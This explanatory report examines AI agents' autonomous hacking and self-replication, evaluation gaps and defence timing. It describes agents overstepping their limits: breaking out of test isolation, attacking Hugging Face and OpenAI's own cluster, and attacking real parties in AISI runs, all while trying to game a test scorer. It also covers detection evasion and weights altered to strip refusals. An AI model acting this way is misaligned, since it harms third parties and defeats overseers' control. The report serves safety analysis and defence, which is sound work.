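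METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress within 12 months, but it wasn't confident because its view had changed several times during the assessment. Interviews suggested that the speed-up came mainly from AI assisting researchers, and there were some signs that fully autonomous work would soon contribute more.

Anthropic's policy sets a threshold that is met when progress reaches twice its earlier rate, plausibly because of AI. The company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July were already past the company's early warning threshold, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. Cotra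 works at METR but took no part in the assessment and didn't see the unredacted version.

There are good reasons to be cautious about the finding. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thinks the report leaves out too much, and notes that METR depends on Anthropic for access. METR acknowledges that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. The finding also depends heavily on unreleased models. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace hadn't otherwise changed.

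The finding is also weaker evidence about dangerous autonomy than it appears, because the index measures how good Anthropic's new models are, not how much research a model could do alone. The quality of new models depends on everything the company does. If people with AI assistants produce better models twice as fast, all the abilities in this comparison, including replication, will improve faster even if no model has become an independent researcher.

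METR's November tests came closer to measuring independent research ability. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff didn't consider any of the evaluations useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Copying a model to a weak server takes persistence and some technical knowledge but no research judgement, and agents could do it at least nine months before these tests. It is therefore already fairly clear that agents learned the easy form of replication while they still needed people to decide what research was worth doing.

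## What have agents done unasked, with and without copying themselves?

In July 2026, AI agents broke into another company's computers although nobody had told them to, so agents no longer show harmful autonomy only on request. It is much less clear whether any agent has copied itself to a new machine unasked.

The company was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI, whose agents carried out the attack, has published a technical report on it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives an outside account of 7 to 13 July. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, most extremely long, so they relied on AI agents to read them. The researchers warn that these agents made mistakes, so their counts are approximate.

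### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. Its test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a piece of software with a known weakness and asks it to exploit that weakness to retrieve a hidden string, called a flag. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, without internet access. But the agents could all install software from the same internal server, and they found ways to use it to send messages and reach the internet.

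On 8 July an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a message on this server asking other agents for ideas. Within hours, more than 50 agents were posting there. By 13 July about 1,200 had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. When the attack began, 533 active agents had already been on the message board for some hours, and METR found that over 90% of them took part.

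The agents found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public. They used these and weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems to run commands on 41 of the company's servers and download four private code repositories. They went from controlling part of one server to having administrator access across several clusters in less than 13 hours.

Most of the agents were trying to find out how ExploitGym was scored. They had already worked out how to generate the flag for any task, but they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject flags obtained by cheating. OpenAI hadn't switched on any such check, so they could have passed by submitting the flags. METR had an AI classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. It found that 97 hoped to learn about the scorer or get access to it, 25 were following another agent's assignment, and 21 mentioned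 helping their peers.

### When OpenAI found out

The attack followed two months of similar behaviour in training and testing. The table gives the main episodes.

| What the agents did | When | When OpenAI noticed | When it became public | Model weights copied? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left each other messages and reached the internet during training | 12–26 May | About 26 May, by one internal team | By 26 August | Not stated |
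| Took over the internal software server | 26 June–5 July | Alert on 27 June; takeover found on 5 July | By 26 August | Not stated |
| Attacked Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July (Hugging Face); 21 July (OpenAI) | Not stated |
| Took over part of OpenAI's own computing cluster | 19 July | 19 July | By 26 August | Not stated |

After the alert on 27 June, on-call staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run but advised that it didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after the server had crashed, they found that agents had made themselves administrators. OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed testing on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

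Hugging Face discovered the attack on its systems before OpenAI did. OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents nine days after they first ran commands on those systems, and only because it was investigating the separate takeover of its own cluster. OpenAI estimates that the system it now uses to monitor agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

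OpenAI doesn't say in its report whether agents copied any model weights in these episodes. In late July it locked down the weights of the unreleased research model behind most of the attack as a precaution, which isn't evidence either way. METR couldn't settle the matter because its agreement with OpenAI excluded the extent of the security breach. On 19 July agents gained administrator control of a cluster at OpenAI and read 956 stored passwords and keys. OpenAI doesn't say whether they could have reached any weights from there.

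### How much skill did the attack take?

The agents could adapt when a strategy failed. OpenAI closed their route to the internet on 6 July, and two days later they had found a different, previously unknown weakness in the rebuilt server. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgetown University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that this was the highest level of autonomy yet seen from a language model in a cyber operation. He spoke the day after OpenAI's disclosure, before either detailed report had come out.

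But the attack is poor evidence of what one agent can do. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, some with enough budget to run for days, and they could share discoveries on the message board, so only one of them had to make each discovery. If each agent has an independent 0.5% chance of finding a way in, the chance that at least one of a thousand succeeds is over 99%, and the rest can then copy its method. This is roughly what happened. One agent found the working credentials and later the first way to extract data from Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds of others joined in after a second agent reproduced and posted the method. METR thinks the group reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability would probably have missed.

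The agents' judgement was much worse than their hacking, so an agent can evidently do serious damage well before it is a good researcher. Many had no clear idea how breaking into Hugging Face would help them, and some thought the company might be hosting the scorer. One proposed a risky action, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none did. Over the days METR studied, the agents never found a general way to fool the scorer they imagined. In METR's November tests, too, models did worst on tasks that required judgement.

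### How much was the test to blame?

OpenAI describes the attack as an outlier caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, a very persistent model and messages from other agents. There is good evidence that impossible tasks contributed. OpenAI's version of ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

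The choice of model mattered too. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can use, but OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, models were over 100 times less likely to attack outside systems when using the harness and instructions that customers get.

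That is a large reduction, but companies run a great many agents. If agents attacked outside systems in 1% of runs under test conditions and 0.01% under customers' conditions, a million customer runs would still include a hundred attacks. Instructions alone also may not keep working. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* found that safety reminders in the prompt gave only superficial protection against behaviour changes in agents that build up their own memories and tools over time. The two groups measured different things, so both results could be right.

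The missing safeguards explain why nothing stopped the agents, but not why they attempted the attack. Their instructions limited them to the intended weakness, and many wrote in their reasoning that Hugging Face was out of scope. One refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another continued with the attack but avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines.

Training had rewarded similar behaviour, which partly explains the attack. In one exercise, an agent had to make a social media post show a particular time, but the website had no such setting. The agent gave itself administrator rights on the machine, used them to change the time and received a reward. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common over one of the training runs behind the research model. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports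 this finding. A habit learned in training can appear wherever the expected tools don't work, so the attack looks less like an accident of one badly designed test.

According to The Decoder, Anthropic has also reported agents that escaped their test environments to cheat on tasks, and METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. These companies look most closely at their own tests and training runs, so we can't infer from the known cases how often agents misbehave elsewhere.

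### Did the agents have any reason to copy themselves?

The agents had very little reason to copy themselves. They were trying to pass a test, and a copy on another company's server would not have helped. OpenAI was already running tens of thousands of agents for them to work with. So even if no agent copied its weights, we can't infer that the agents were unable to.

The agents in the July attack could probably have replicated, at least in easy conditions. When Air and colleagues told GPT-5.4, a model from March, to install another model on a weak server, it succeeded in a third of the runs in which it cooperated. The models in the July attack were newer and very likely better. The order of events therefore depends on whether we look at ability or behaviour. Agents could do the easy form of replication on request before July, but the first large-scale harm they did on their own initiative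 was hacking.

The agents did pass on what they knew. About ten hours after the message board began, the agent that had started it met a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget, and sent it a compressed file of its findings. The newcomer went on to coordinate hundreds of others. Some agents also saved their notes on the board in case their machines were reset. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found keys and code left over from the earlier attacks and used them to regain administrator access. Work could therefore continue after the agent that began it had stopped, which is one benefit of replication.

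The agents showed little sign of self-preservation. They volunteered for experiments that could end their own runs so that the others would learn more about the scorer. One went ahead after another agent told it to do so only if it accepted "permadeath". A few were reluctant, including one that tried to delay its experiment by two hours. Many volunteers believed they had already spoiled their chance of passing, so they thought they had little to lose. Still, a desire to survive is the motive people most often suggest for unprompted replication, and if it were strong in these models, it should have shown up here.

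The attack would have been harder to stop if the agents had copied themselves to other computers. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, for reasons METR could not establish. All eleven agents that METR ranked as the most important coordinators were gone by early that day. Activity fell sharply, and Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. Every agent was running on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could end the attack by shutting down its own machines, but it could not have shut down copies running elsewhere that way.

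The agents did leave a small program running on Hugging Face's servers, which fetched commands and sent back the results. Installing this kind of malware on many servers is different from copying a model, because the program could not plan or respond to anything unexpected and was useless without an agent sending it commands. A copied model can keep making decisions after the original is gone. An agent that spreads malware unasked has shown that it is willing to take over machines, but not that it would or could copy itself.

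### Testing whether agents copy themselves unasked

Tests that instruct an agent to copy itself can't measure its willingness to do so unasked. In February 2026 the Shanghai AI Laboratory added a scenario to *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* in which an agent is repeatedly threatened with termination and could copy itself to survive. This is closer to the behaviour that people fear, but the threats supply a motive that was absent at OpenAI. An agent that copied itself in this scenario would show that pressure can produce the behaviour. Estimating how often it would happen in ordinary work requires comparison runs without threats.

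Rare behaviour is also hard to detect. If an agent never copies itself in 100 runs, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. An evaluator would need about 30,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing something that happens once in 10,000 runs. Use of the message board was fairly rare too. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents, and about 1,200 of them used the board, which is 6% at most.

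Testing agents one at a time could miss such behaviour entirely. An agent tested alone would have had no message board to join and no shared credentials to use. Most of the 700 attackers joined something that others had started. Unprompted copying could spread the same way if one agent worked out how to do it and posted instructions. So evaluators who want to know whether agents will replicate unasked should test them in large groups as well as alone.

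### Agents made of text files

Text-file agents like OpenClaw need very little skill to copy themselves. The files that distinguish one agent from another typically total about 50 kilobytes. To make a copy, the agent rents a small server, installs the free framework, transfers its files and starts the program. It can do all this with ordinary commands if its owner has given it access to a cloud account.

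The model that Claude and GPT agents installed in Palisade's tests takes up about 119 gigabytes, over two million times as much as the text files. On a slow home connection of 10 megabits a second, the model would take about 26 hours to upload, while the text files would take a fraction of a second. The text-file agent also doesn't need an expensive graphics processor or the knowledge to set up a model on one.

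| What spreads | Size | What each copy needs | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple remote-controlled malware | Often kilobytes | A compromised machine and someone sending commands | The machine's owner, or whoever can cut off the commands |
| Text-file agent | About 50 kilobytes | A small server, access to a hosted model, usually money | The server company or the model company |
| Agent with its own weights | Often tens or hundreds of gigabytes | Enough memory and processing power to run the model | Only someone who can find and disable every copy |

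The company that provides a text-file agent's model can refuse its requests, the company that rents out its server can delete it, and a payment company can freeze its money. None of these measures is certain to work. The companies first have to notice the agent, which may look like any other web application that calls a language model. An agent that loses access to one model can also switch to another, and could in principle use an open-weight model that several companies offer.

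A population of such agents could also evolve. They can edit their own files, so copies will diverge, and the versions that are best at spreading and avoiding attention will become more common, even if no agent intended this. Faster copying would speed this up. Evolution would probably make the agents better at scams, begging for money or finding free servers, but it couldn't make them much more intelligent than the models they call.

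Some evidence about these agents' current behaviour is reassuring. The Shanghai AI Laboratory monitored OpenClaw while it interacted with other agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and concluded that such interaction need not make agents less safe. But a study of agents talking to each other is only indirect evidence about whether they would copy themselves.

Text-file agents support the "replication first" hypothesis only if replication means starting another working agent without human help, which became possible long before agents could break into a company like Hugging Face. A stricter definition requires that the copies can keep running when nobody is willing to host them. Text-file agents don't do this harder part themselves, because they rely on the companies that run their models. They therefore provide little evidence about whether models acquire the skills for independent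 survival before or after those for hacking.

The distinction could matter less if agents learn to provide their own hosts. The worm built by Guan and colleagues did this when its copies on weak machines used models running on stronger infected ones. Those copies were as dependent on a host as a text-file agent is, but no company could have cut them off by closing an account.

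## What can tests without defenders say about defended networks?

Tests without defenders show fairly well what agents can do to neglected machines, but they are a poor guide to guarded networks. In 2026 a few research groups switched defences on to see how much they hindered the attackers. The effect ranged from complete prevention to no difference.

### What most tests leave out

A company's network usually has several layers of protection, so one layer may catch an attacker who gets past another. Filters in front of a website block suspicious requests, and limits on login attempts slow down password guessing. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software monitors each computer for suspicious behaviour and can disconnect that computer from the rest of the network. Staff investigate security alerts.

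Air and colleagues acknowledge that the servers in Palisade's replication test had none of these layers. Each server also kept its login details where an agent could find them after breaking into the web application. Real web applications rarely expose login details this way, so a real attacker would usually need extra steps to get from the application to the server it runs on. The prompt also named the target, so the agent did not have to search for a vulnerable server with a suitable graphics processor.

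How much these omissions matter depends on the agent's goal. An attacker who wants one bank's records has to get past that bank's defences, but an agent that only needs machines to run on can take over the weakest ones it finds. Tests on weak servers are therefore more informative about replication than about most other cyber attacks.

If one reachable server in 10,000 were vulnerable, unmonitored and equipped with the right processor, an agent that succeeds on 81% of such servers, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in Palisade's test, would have to check about 12,000 servers for each copy it made. Automated scanning could cover that many quickly, although working out which servers are vulnerable would take longer. The one-in-10,000 figure is an illustration, and the true share could be far lower.

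### The experts' objections

Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive cybersecurity specialist, told The Guardian that Palisade's test environments were "like soft jelly in many cases", according to Futurism. He thought the results might look much less frightening on a company network with even a medium level of monitoring. He also argued that sending 100 gigabytes through such a network for every new copy would expose the agent.

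Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* quotes similar objections from Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence. He saw the experiment as a series of fairly standard intrusion tasks. He also thought a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could not feasibly copy itself at present, because it needs too much computing power. He was more worried about criminals using agents to speed up familiar attacks.

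The objection about size is strong for an office network, where few people move 100 gigabytes at a time. It is weaker for the data centres that have suitable processors, because their users routinely transfer large models. Palisade's agents also used several transfer methods and sometimes downloaded the model from a public site, so defenders would have no single pattern to look for. At one gigabit a second, the 119-gigabyte Qwen model takes about 16 minutes to send.

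Air and colleagues add that each copy took 30 to 60 minutes, while companies take a median of 10 days to detect an intrusion. This comparison probably overstates the agents' advantage. The 10-day figure presumably includes many intruders who tried to avoid detection, and nobody has shown that a self-copying agent could stay hidden for as long.

Models are also getting smaller for a given level of ability. At two bytes per parameter, Qwen3.6-27B takes up about 54 gigabytes, less than half as much as the larger Qwen model, and it made working copies more often. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, it would take up about 14 gigabytes, possibly with some loss of ability. Suitable processors are becoming more common too. Antoine Casanova-Mazet of HIM Business School described the system to Live Science as a "worm with a planner attached". He thought the speed of improvement was what was new.

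Smaller models would weaken the objection about conspicuous transfers, but not the one about monitoring. The agent would still have to break in, which can set off an alarm before any copying starts.

### AISI's simulated networks

The AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, in which an attack takes 32 steps from initial exploration to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

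A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts. If the two versions were equally good, a gap this large in favour of the newer one would still appear about one time in five. But the newer version was also the first model to complete AISI's other simulated network, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

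Neither network had active defenders or defensive software. The agents started with access to the network and were not penalised for setting off alerts. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company systems once it had network access, but AISI could not tell from these tests whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

When a test doesn't penalise an agent for triggering alerts, the agent has no reason to avoid them, so the evaluator doesn't learn whether it could. Evading detection may well be a separate skill from attacking. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security laboratory that tests AI models, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on individual tasks in simulated network attack, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On evasion, Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%. An intrusion that needed four independent acts of evasion, each with a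 52% chance of success, would go undetected only about 7% of the time.

Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. However, Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in a separate OpenAI assessment, Astra found a way to gain higher privileges on a hardened operating system within 12 hours. These results needn't conflict, because "hardened" can describe a single well-protected program or a whole guarded system.

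### Adding defenders to the same network

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez et al., 2026) provides the most direct comparison. Opus 4.6 attacked four practice networks, first undefended and then with AI agents defending them. The researchers counted the flags it collected on two of the networks and the machines it fully controlled on the other two.

| Network | No defender | Opus 4.6 defending | Smaller model defending |
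|---|---|---|---|
| 6 machines | 6 of 6 flags | 0 flags | 0 flags |
| 30 machines | 20 of 30 flags | 0 flags | 0 flags |
| Technology company, about 20 machines | 11 machines in 4 h 11 min | 6 machines in 12 h 9 min | 11 machines in 4 h 45 min |
| Two linked organisations, about 15 machines | 16 machines in about 48 h | 0 machines in 6 h 53 min | 0 machines in 4 h 39 min |

The zeros in the first two rows depended on defenders having access to every machine. When a single defender guarded one machine, the attacker still collected 4 of 6 flags on the small network and 18 to 21 of 30 on the larger one. One central agent protected all 30 machines for $1.31 in model fees, so full coverage can be inexpensive.

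Opus 4.6 was also the best replicator in Palisade's test. So a model that usually copies itself on weak servers can fail completely against a well-covered network.

But the defenders probably helped less than the table suggests. On the 30-machine network, they blocked incoming traffic so thoroughly that every server became unreachable. A company can't do that to its public website. The researchers scored flags and didn't score whether the servers still worked for ordinary users.

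On the technology company's network, the attacker ended with 6 machines in the defended session, and with 11 and 6 in the two undefended sessions. The lower undefended count was partly due to workstations crashing. The longer attack time is better evidence that the defender helped than the number of machines. Even so, the attacker took over the system that manages the company's accounts. A defensive tool can also give an attacker another way in. Here, the defender had changed the staff passwords but left the factory passwords on the monitoring software, whose logs contained the new staff passwords.

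The last row compares sessions of very different lengths. In an undefended session of about four hours, the attacker controlled only 3 of the machines in the two linked organisations, so the fairer comparison is between 3 machines and none. The attacker controlled no machines in the smaller model's defended session, even though that model never detected it and put its blocking rules on the wrong machine. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues credit strong passwords and login limits that were already in place. But the undefended network had those too, so chance and the short session probably contributed. One defended run per model is too few to separate these causes.

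The defenders also had advantages that few real security teams have. On the networks of the technology company and the two linked organisations, they had a 30-minute head start and knew the layout and every administrator password. The attacker was noisy despite instructions to be stealthy, which the researchers say probably made detection look easier than it would be against a careful intruder. Alias Robotics, the security company that led the study, also has a commercial interest in defensive AI.

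Prinos and Brush (2026), in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, tested Microsoft Defender, a commercial defence, against an automated attack product made by their employer, Horizon3.ai. In early trials Defender locked accounts, isolated machines and stopped the attacks so quickly that several runs in a row produced almost no data. Defender was unusually sensitive in these trials because warnings left over from previous runs had marked the machines as high risk. The researchers cleared these warnings before later runs.

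They used an extended version of a public practice network called GOAD. *Cochise* (2026) describes language-model agents with a very simple harness taking over all of GOAD in 3 of 5 runs for each of two models, with no active defenders. The attackers were different, so the comparison doesn't measure Defender's effect precisely, but it is further evidence that success on a practice network can depend heavily on whether the network is defended.

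Real networks are often less well guarded than this. Prinos and Brush cite research in which the detection rules of three security products covered only about half of a standard list of attack techniques. In another study they cite, security teams received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01%, or about 2 to 13, concerned real attacks. O'Reilly's "medium level of monitoring" would certainly record a noisy agent, but someone would also have to notice the agent in time.

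Well-run organisations also have security gaps. AISI staff spent two weeks using leading models to search a copy of their own research platform for flaws, and found a previously unknown one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users.

Comparing a network with and without defenders doesn't show how much defence is enough. *ZERO-APT* (2026) criticises existing tests for measuring attacks without any pressure from detection, and proposes testing at several levels of that pressure. An evaluator could then see at what level an agent starts to fail, and whether newer models succeed at higher levels.

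### Why scores can also be too low

A model that refuses a task may still be able to do it. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in tests that try to talk it into forbidden hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Suppose both models could complete an attack 80% of the time when they didn't refuse, and refused at these rates. If an evaluator counted refusals as failures, Sol would score 33% and Astra 7%. Astra, the newer model, would look much less dangerous, but anyone who obtained a version without the safety training would find it as capable as Sol.

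Technical faults can also hide ability. In tests by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 8 of 10 runs with Claude Opus 4.5 on one practice network ended early because connections dropped or tools froze. In sessions longer than eight hours, the harness shortened the agent's record of its work and lost passwords the agent had already found, so the agent had to repeat steps. Palisade didn't tune its harnesses to particular open-weight models or train any model to replicate. Doing either could have raised the success rates it measured.

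Evaluators also limit how much a model can write. AISI allows 2.5 million tokens per task when it measures time horizons for hacking, but up to 100 million on its simulated networks, where Mythos Preview was still improving at the limit. The lower cap makes models easier to compare over time but understates what they can do.

Even with this cap, AISI's tasks have become too easy. Six of them take human experts eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and the sixth whenever AISI removed the cap. In February 2026 AISI estimated that time horizons for hacking were doubling every 4.7 months, down from its earlier figure of eight months. Both models beat that trend, but AISI can't tell by how much without harder tasks.

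A model that recognises a test could score too low because it refuses, or too high because it takes risks that it would avoid on a real network.

Leaving out defenders overstates an agent's ability to attack guarded networks, while refusals and token limits lead tests to understate its ability against any network. These errors can't be expected to cancel out, and no single correction factor can turn a test score into a real-world success rate.

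### Containment limits what evaluators can test

Test environments need their own defences to keep agents from harming anyone outside. Containing agents becomes harder as they improve, because a realistic test gives them the same tools and access a real attacker would have.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes how AISI got this balance wrong in July 2026. It had given agents open internet access to download tools and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations, including an attempt to slip malicious code into a public software project. No agent broke out of its test environment, since internet access was part of the design. The activity began on 25 July, but AISI had no live monitoring of the runs, and its general security monitoring raised the alarm only on 28 July.

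AISI stopped the related tests within an hour and disabled internal access to its most capable models. It had considered open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admits it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough. It is now adding live monitoring and finer control over which parts of the internet an agent can reach.

No responsible evaluator can let an agent look for real servers to attack, so evidence about how easily agents find suitable ones will have to come from simulations. These may be easier or harder to search than the internet.

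Tests with defenders also need especially good containment. When defenders blocked the intended targets, some of the attacking agents run by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues attacked the platform hosting the network, until the researchers explicitly ruled it out of scope. Nearly impossible tasks also contributed to the Hugging Face attack. Adding defenders makes a task harder, so the most informative tests of defended networks may also be the most likely to lead agents to go beyond the test's limits.

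Pausing is safer in the short term but leaves evaluators with less information. In August 2026 OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet new security requirements, which included isolated test environments and restricted network access. A pause like this does little harm if development stops as well, but if a company keeps training models while its evaluators wait, its newest models go untested. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, time horizons would grow by more than half during a three-month wait.

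### How to read a score

What a test shows depends first on the help the evaluators gave the agent, such as a named target, a password, a way in or unlimited time. A success proves that the agent can do the task with that help. The agent's success rate with the help is normally an upper limit on its rate without it, but a better harness or a larger budget could raise the rate above that limit.

| Feature of the test | Likely error | Test that would narrow the gap |
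|---|---|---|
| No monitoring or response | Too high for guarded networks | Same network and time limit, with detection switched on |
| Target named in the prompt | Too high for spread across the internet | A simulated network with many unsuitable machines |
| Refusals counted as failures | Too low for a cooperative model | Separate scores for runs in which the model cooperates |
| Low limit on time or tokens | Too low for a patient attacker | Higher limits until the score stops rising |
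| Every task solved | Lower limit only | Longer and harder tasks |
| Defender makes services unreachable | Too low for a working business | Same defence, with a penalty for disrupting ordinary users |

In Palisade's test, Opus 4.6 succeeded 81% of the time against weak, unguarded servers that had suitable processors and whose addresses it already knew. With the same harness, it would probably succeed much less often against guarded servers. A newer model or a better harness could raise the success rate on the original servers.

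Repeating Palisade's test with EDR software running on the servers would show much more about how agents fare on defended networks, especially if the researchers again recorded how far each run got. If agents still broke in but the software caught them copying the weights, O'Reilly's objection about size would be correct, though smaller models would gradually overcome it. If the software stopped them from breaking in, smaller models wouldn't help, and agents would have to get better at avoiding detection before they could replicate on guarded servers.

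## Why might defences come later than the capability?

A defence protects a machine only after somebody installs it. Software companies can often write a fix soon after they learn of a flaw, but their customers may take months to install it, and some machines never get it. An agent trying to copy itself can use any machine that is still exposed.

### Attacks now arrive before the patches

When a company publishes a patch (an update that fixes a flaw), attackers can compare the old and new versions of the software to find the flaw. Turning that comparison into a working attack used to take scarce experts a long time. WannaCry, a worm that spread around the world in 2017, struck 59 days after Microsoft published the fix for the flaw it used.

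*Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI has cut this work to hours. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, gave Claude Mythos Preview 18 recent fixes for the part of Firefox that runs code from web pages. The model built eight working attacks in about 12 hours, the first in just under an hour. The fixes appeared in Firefox's public source code a median of 19 days before the release that contained them. The researchers also gave the model 21 fixes for the core of Windows, whose source code is secret. It built eight attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, at an average cost of about $2,000.

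Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's automatic update service for companies, typically takes seven days to offer a fix to 90% of a company's devices, and does not force a restart until day 11. Firefox and Windows are among the quickest products to update, but Xiao and colleagues put the usual time for business software at many weeks or months.

Companies that fix the most urgent flaws first may also be misjudging which flaws are urgent. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as unlikely or less likely to be exploited, and Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14. Triggering a flaw only crashes the machine, but doing so is much of the work of building an attack.

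These tests don't show that a criminal could take over a company within an hour of a patch. The Firefox attacks worked on the browser's code engine alone, and a real attacker must also find targets, deliver the attack and avoid detection. Few people had access to Mythos Preview. Customers could use Claude Opus 4.8, which built two of the Firefox attacks and none of the Windows ones in tests with its safeguards switched off.

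AI also finds new flaws faster than people can easily deal with them. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that selected defenders with early access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, through a programme called Project Glasswing, found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. SecurityWeek reports 271 in Firefox alone. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that the Chinese company Z.ai lists another 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, or about nine per project. Volunteers maintain many such projects in their spare time.

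Unfixed flaws were already a serious problem. According to the blog Hive Security's (2026) summary of Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, attackers got in by exploiting a software flaw in 31% of breaches, more often than by any other method.

### Devices that nobody updates and models that nobody can recall

Household devices are much harder to protect than browsers. The owner of a cheap television box may not know that it needs updates, and the manufacturer may not provide any. Medical devices and factory control systems often can't stop for an update outside fixed maintenance periods.

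The size of existing botnets (networks of hijacked machines) suggests how many household devices are open to attack. One botnet, Kimwolf, included more than 1.8 million Android devices in 2025, according to Cybernews. In 2016, the Mirai botnet used home routers and cameras to knock Amazon, Reddit and other large sites offline for many users. Michael Bailey of Georgia Tech, who studied Mirai, says in Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* that its creators had to do extra work for each new type of processor. AI might automate that work, though he doesn't think Anthropic has shown this convincingly. He expects AI to change the economics of attack and defence more than the kinds of attack.

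Defenders also lose some options when a developer releases a model's weights. A company that hosts its own model can block a dangerous kind of request, ban a user or withdraw the model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that making the weights public permanently removes these options.

For example, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from August 2026, refused direct malicious requests in Anthropic's tests, but cooperated 64% of the time when researchers described the request as an authorised security exercise. The researchers then weakened its refusals by altering its weights, a method known as abliteration. According to Kumari, the refusal rate fell from above 90% to 2% or 3% on two of three sets of harmful requests, and the altered model kept most of its scientific ability. Other developers published altered versions within days of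 the launch.

### How quickly must defenders remove copies?

Suppose each copy of an agent makes *b* new copies a day on average, and defenders remove copies at a rate of *d* a day. After *t* days, the number of copies is

*N*(*t*) = *N*(0) × *e*^((*b* − *d*)*t*)

An average copy lasts 1/*d* days and makes *b*/*d* new copies in that time, so the population grows if *b* is larger than *d* and shrinks if *d* is larger. A population that copies itself slowly can therefore keep growing if its copies last long enough. *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic made this point about worms on cheap hardware.

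If a population would double every *T* days without removals, then *b* = ln(2)/*T*. Defenders stop the spread if they take less than 1/*b*, or about 1.44*T*, days on average to remove a copy. For a population that would double every two days, *b* is about 0.35 a day and the limit is about 2.9 days.

| Case | Doubling time without removals | New copies per copy per day (*b*) | Average removal time needed |
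|---|---|---|---|
| Palisade's servers, fastest copying | 30 minutes | 33 | Under 43 minutes |
| Palisade's servers, slowest copying | 60 minutes | 17 | Under 87 minutes |
| Household devices | 1 day | 0.69 | Under 1.4 days |
| Household devices | 2 days | 0.35 | Under 2.9 days |
| Household devices | 5 days | 0.14 | Under 7.2 days |

The first two rows assume that every attempt succeeds. If only 33% succeeded, as with Qwen3.6-27B, defenders would have between 1¾ and 3½ hours. The household rows are illustrations, because Zhou and Freeman say only that the population might have a doubling time "of days".

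Air and colleagues cite a median detection time of 10 days, from a report that the security company Mandiant published in 2024. The incidents of July 2026 provide a few newer figures. Hugging Face took about two days to lock out OpenAI's agents, AISI took about three to notice its own agents' unauthorised activity, and OpenAI took nine to link the Hugging Face attack to its agents. These are all technically skilled organisations, and most owners of television boxes would presumably take much longer.

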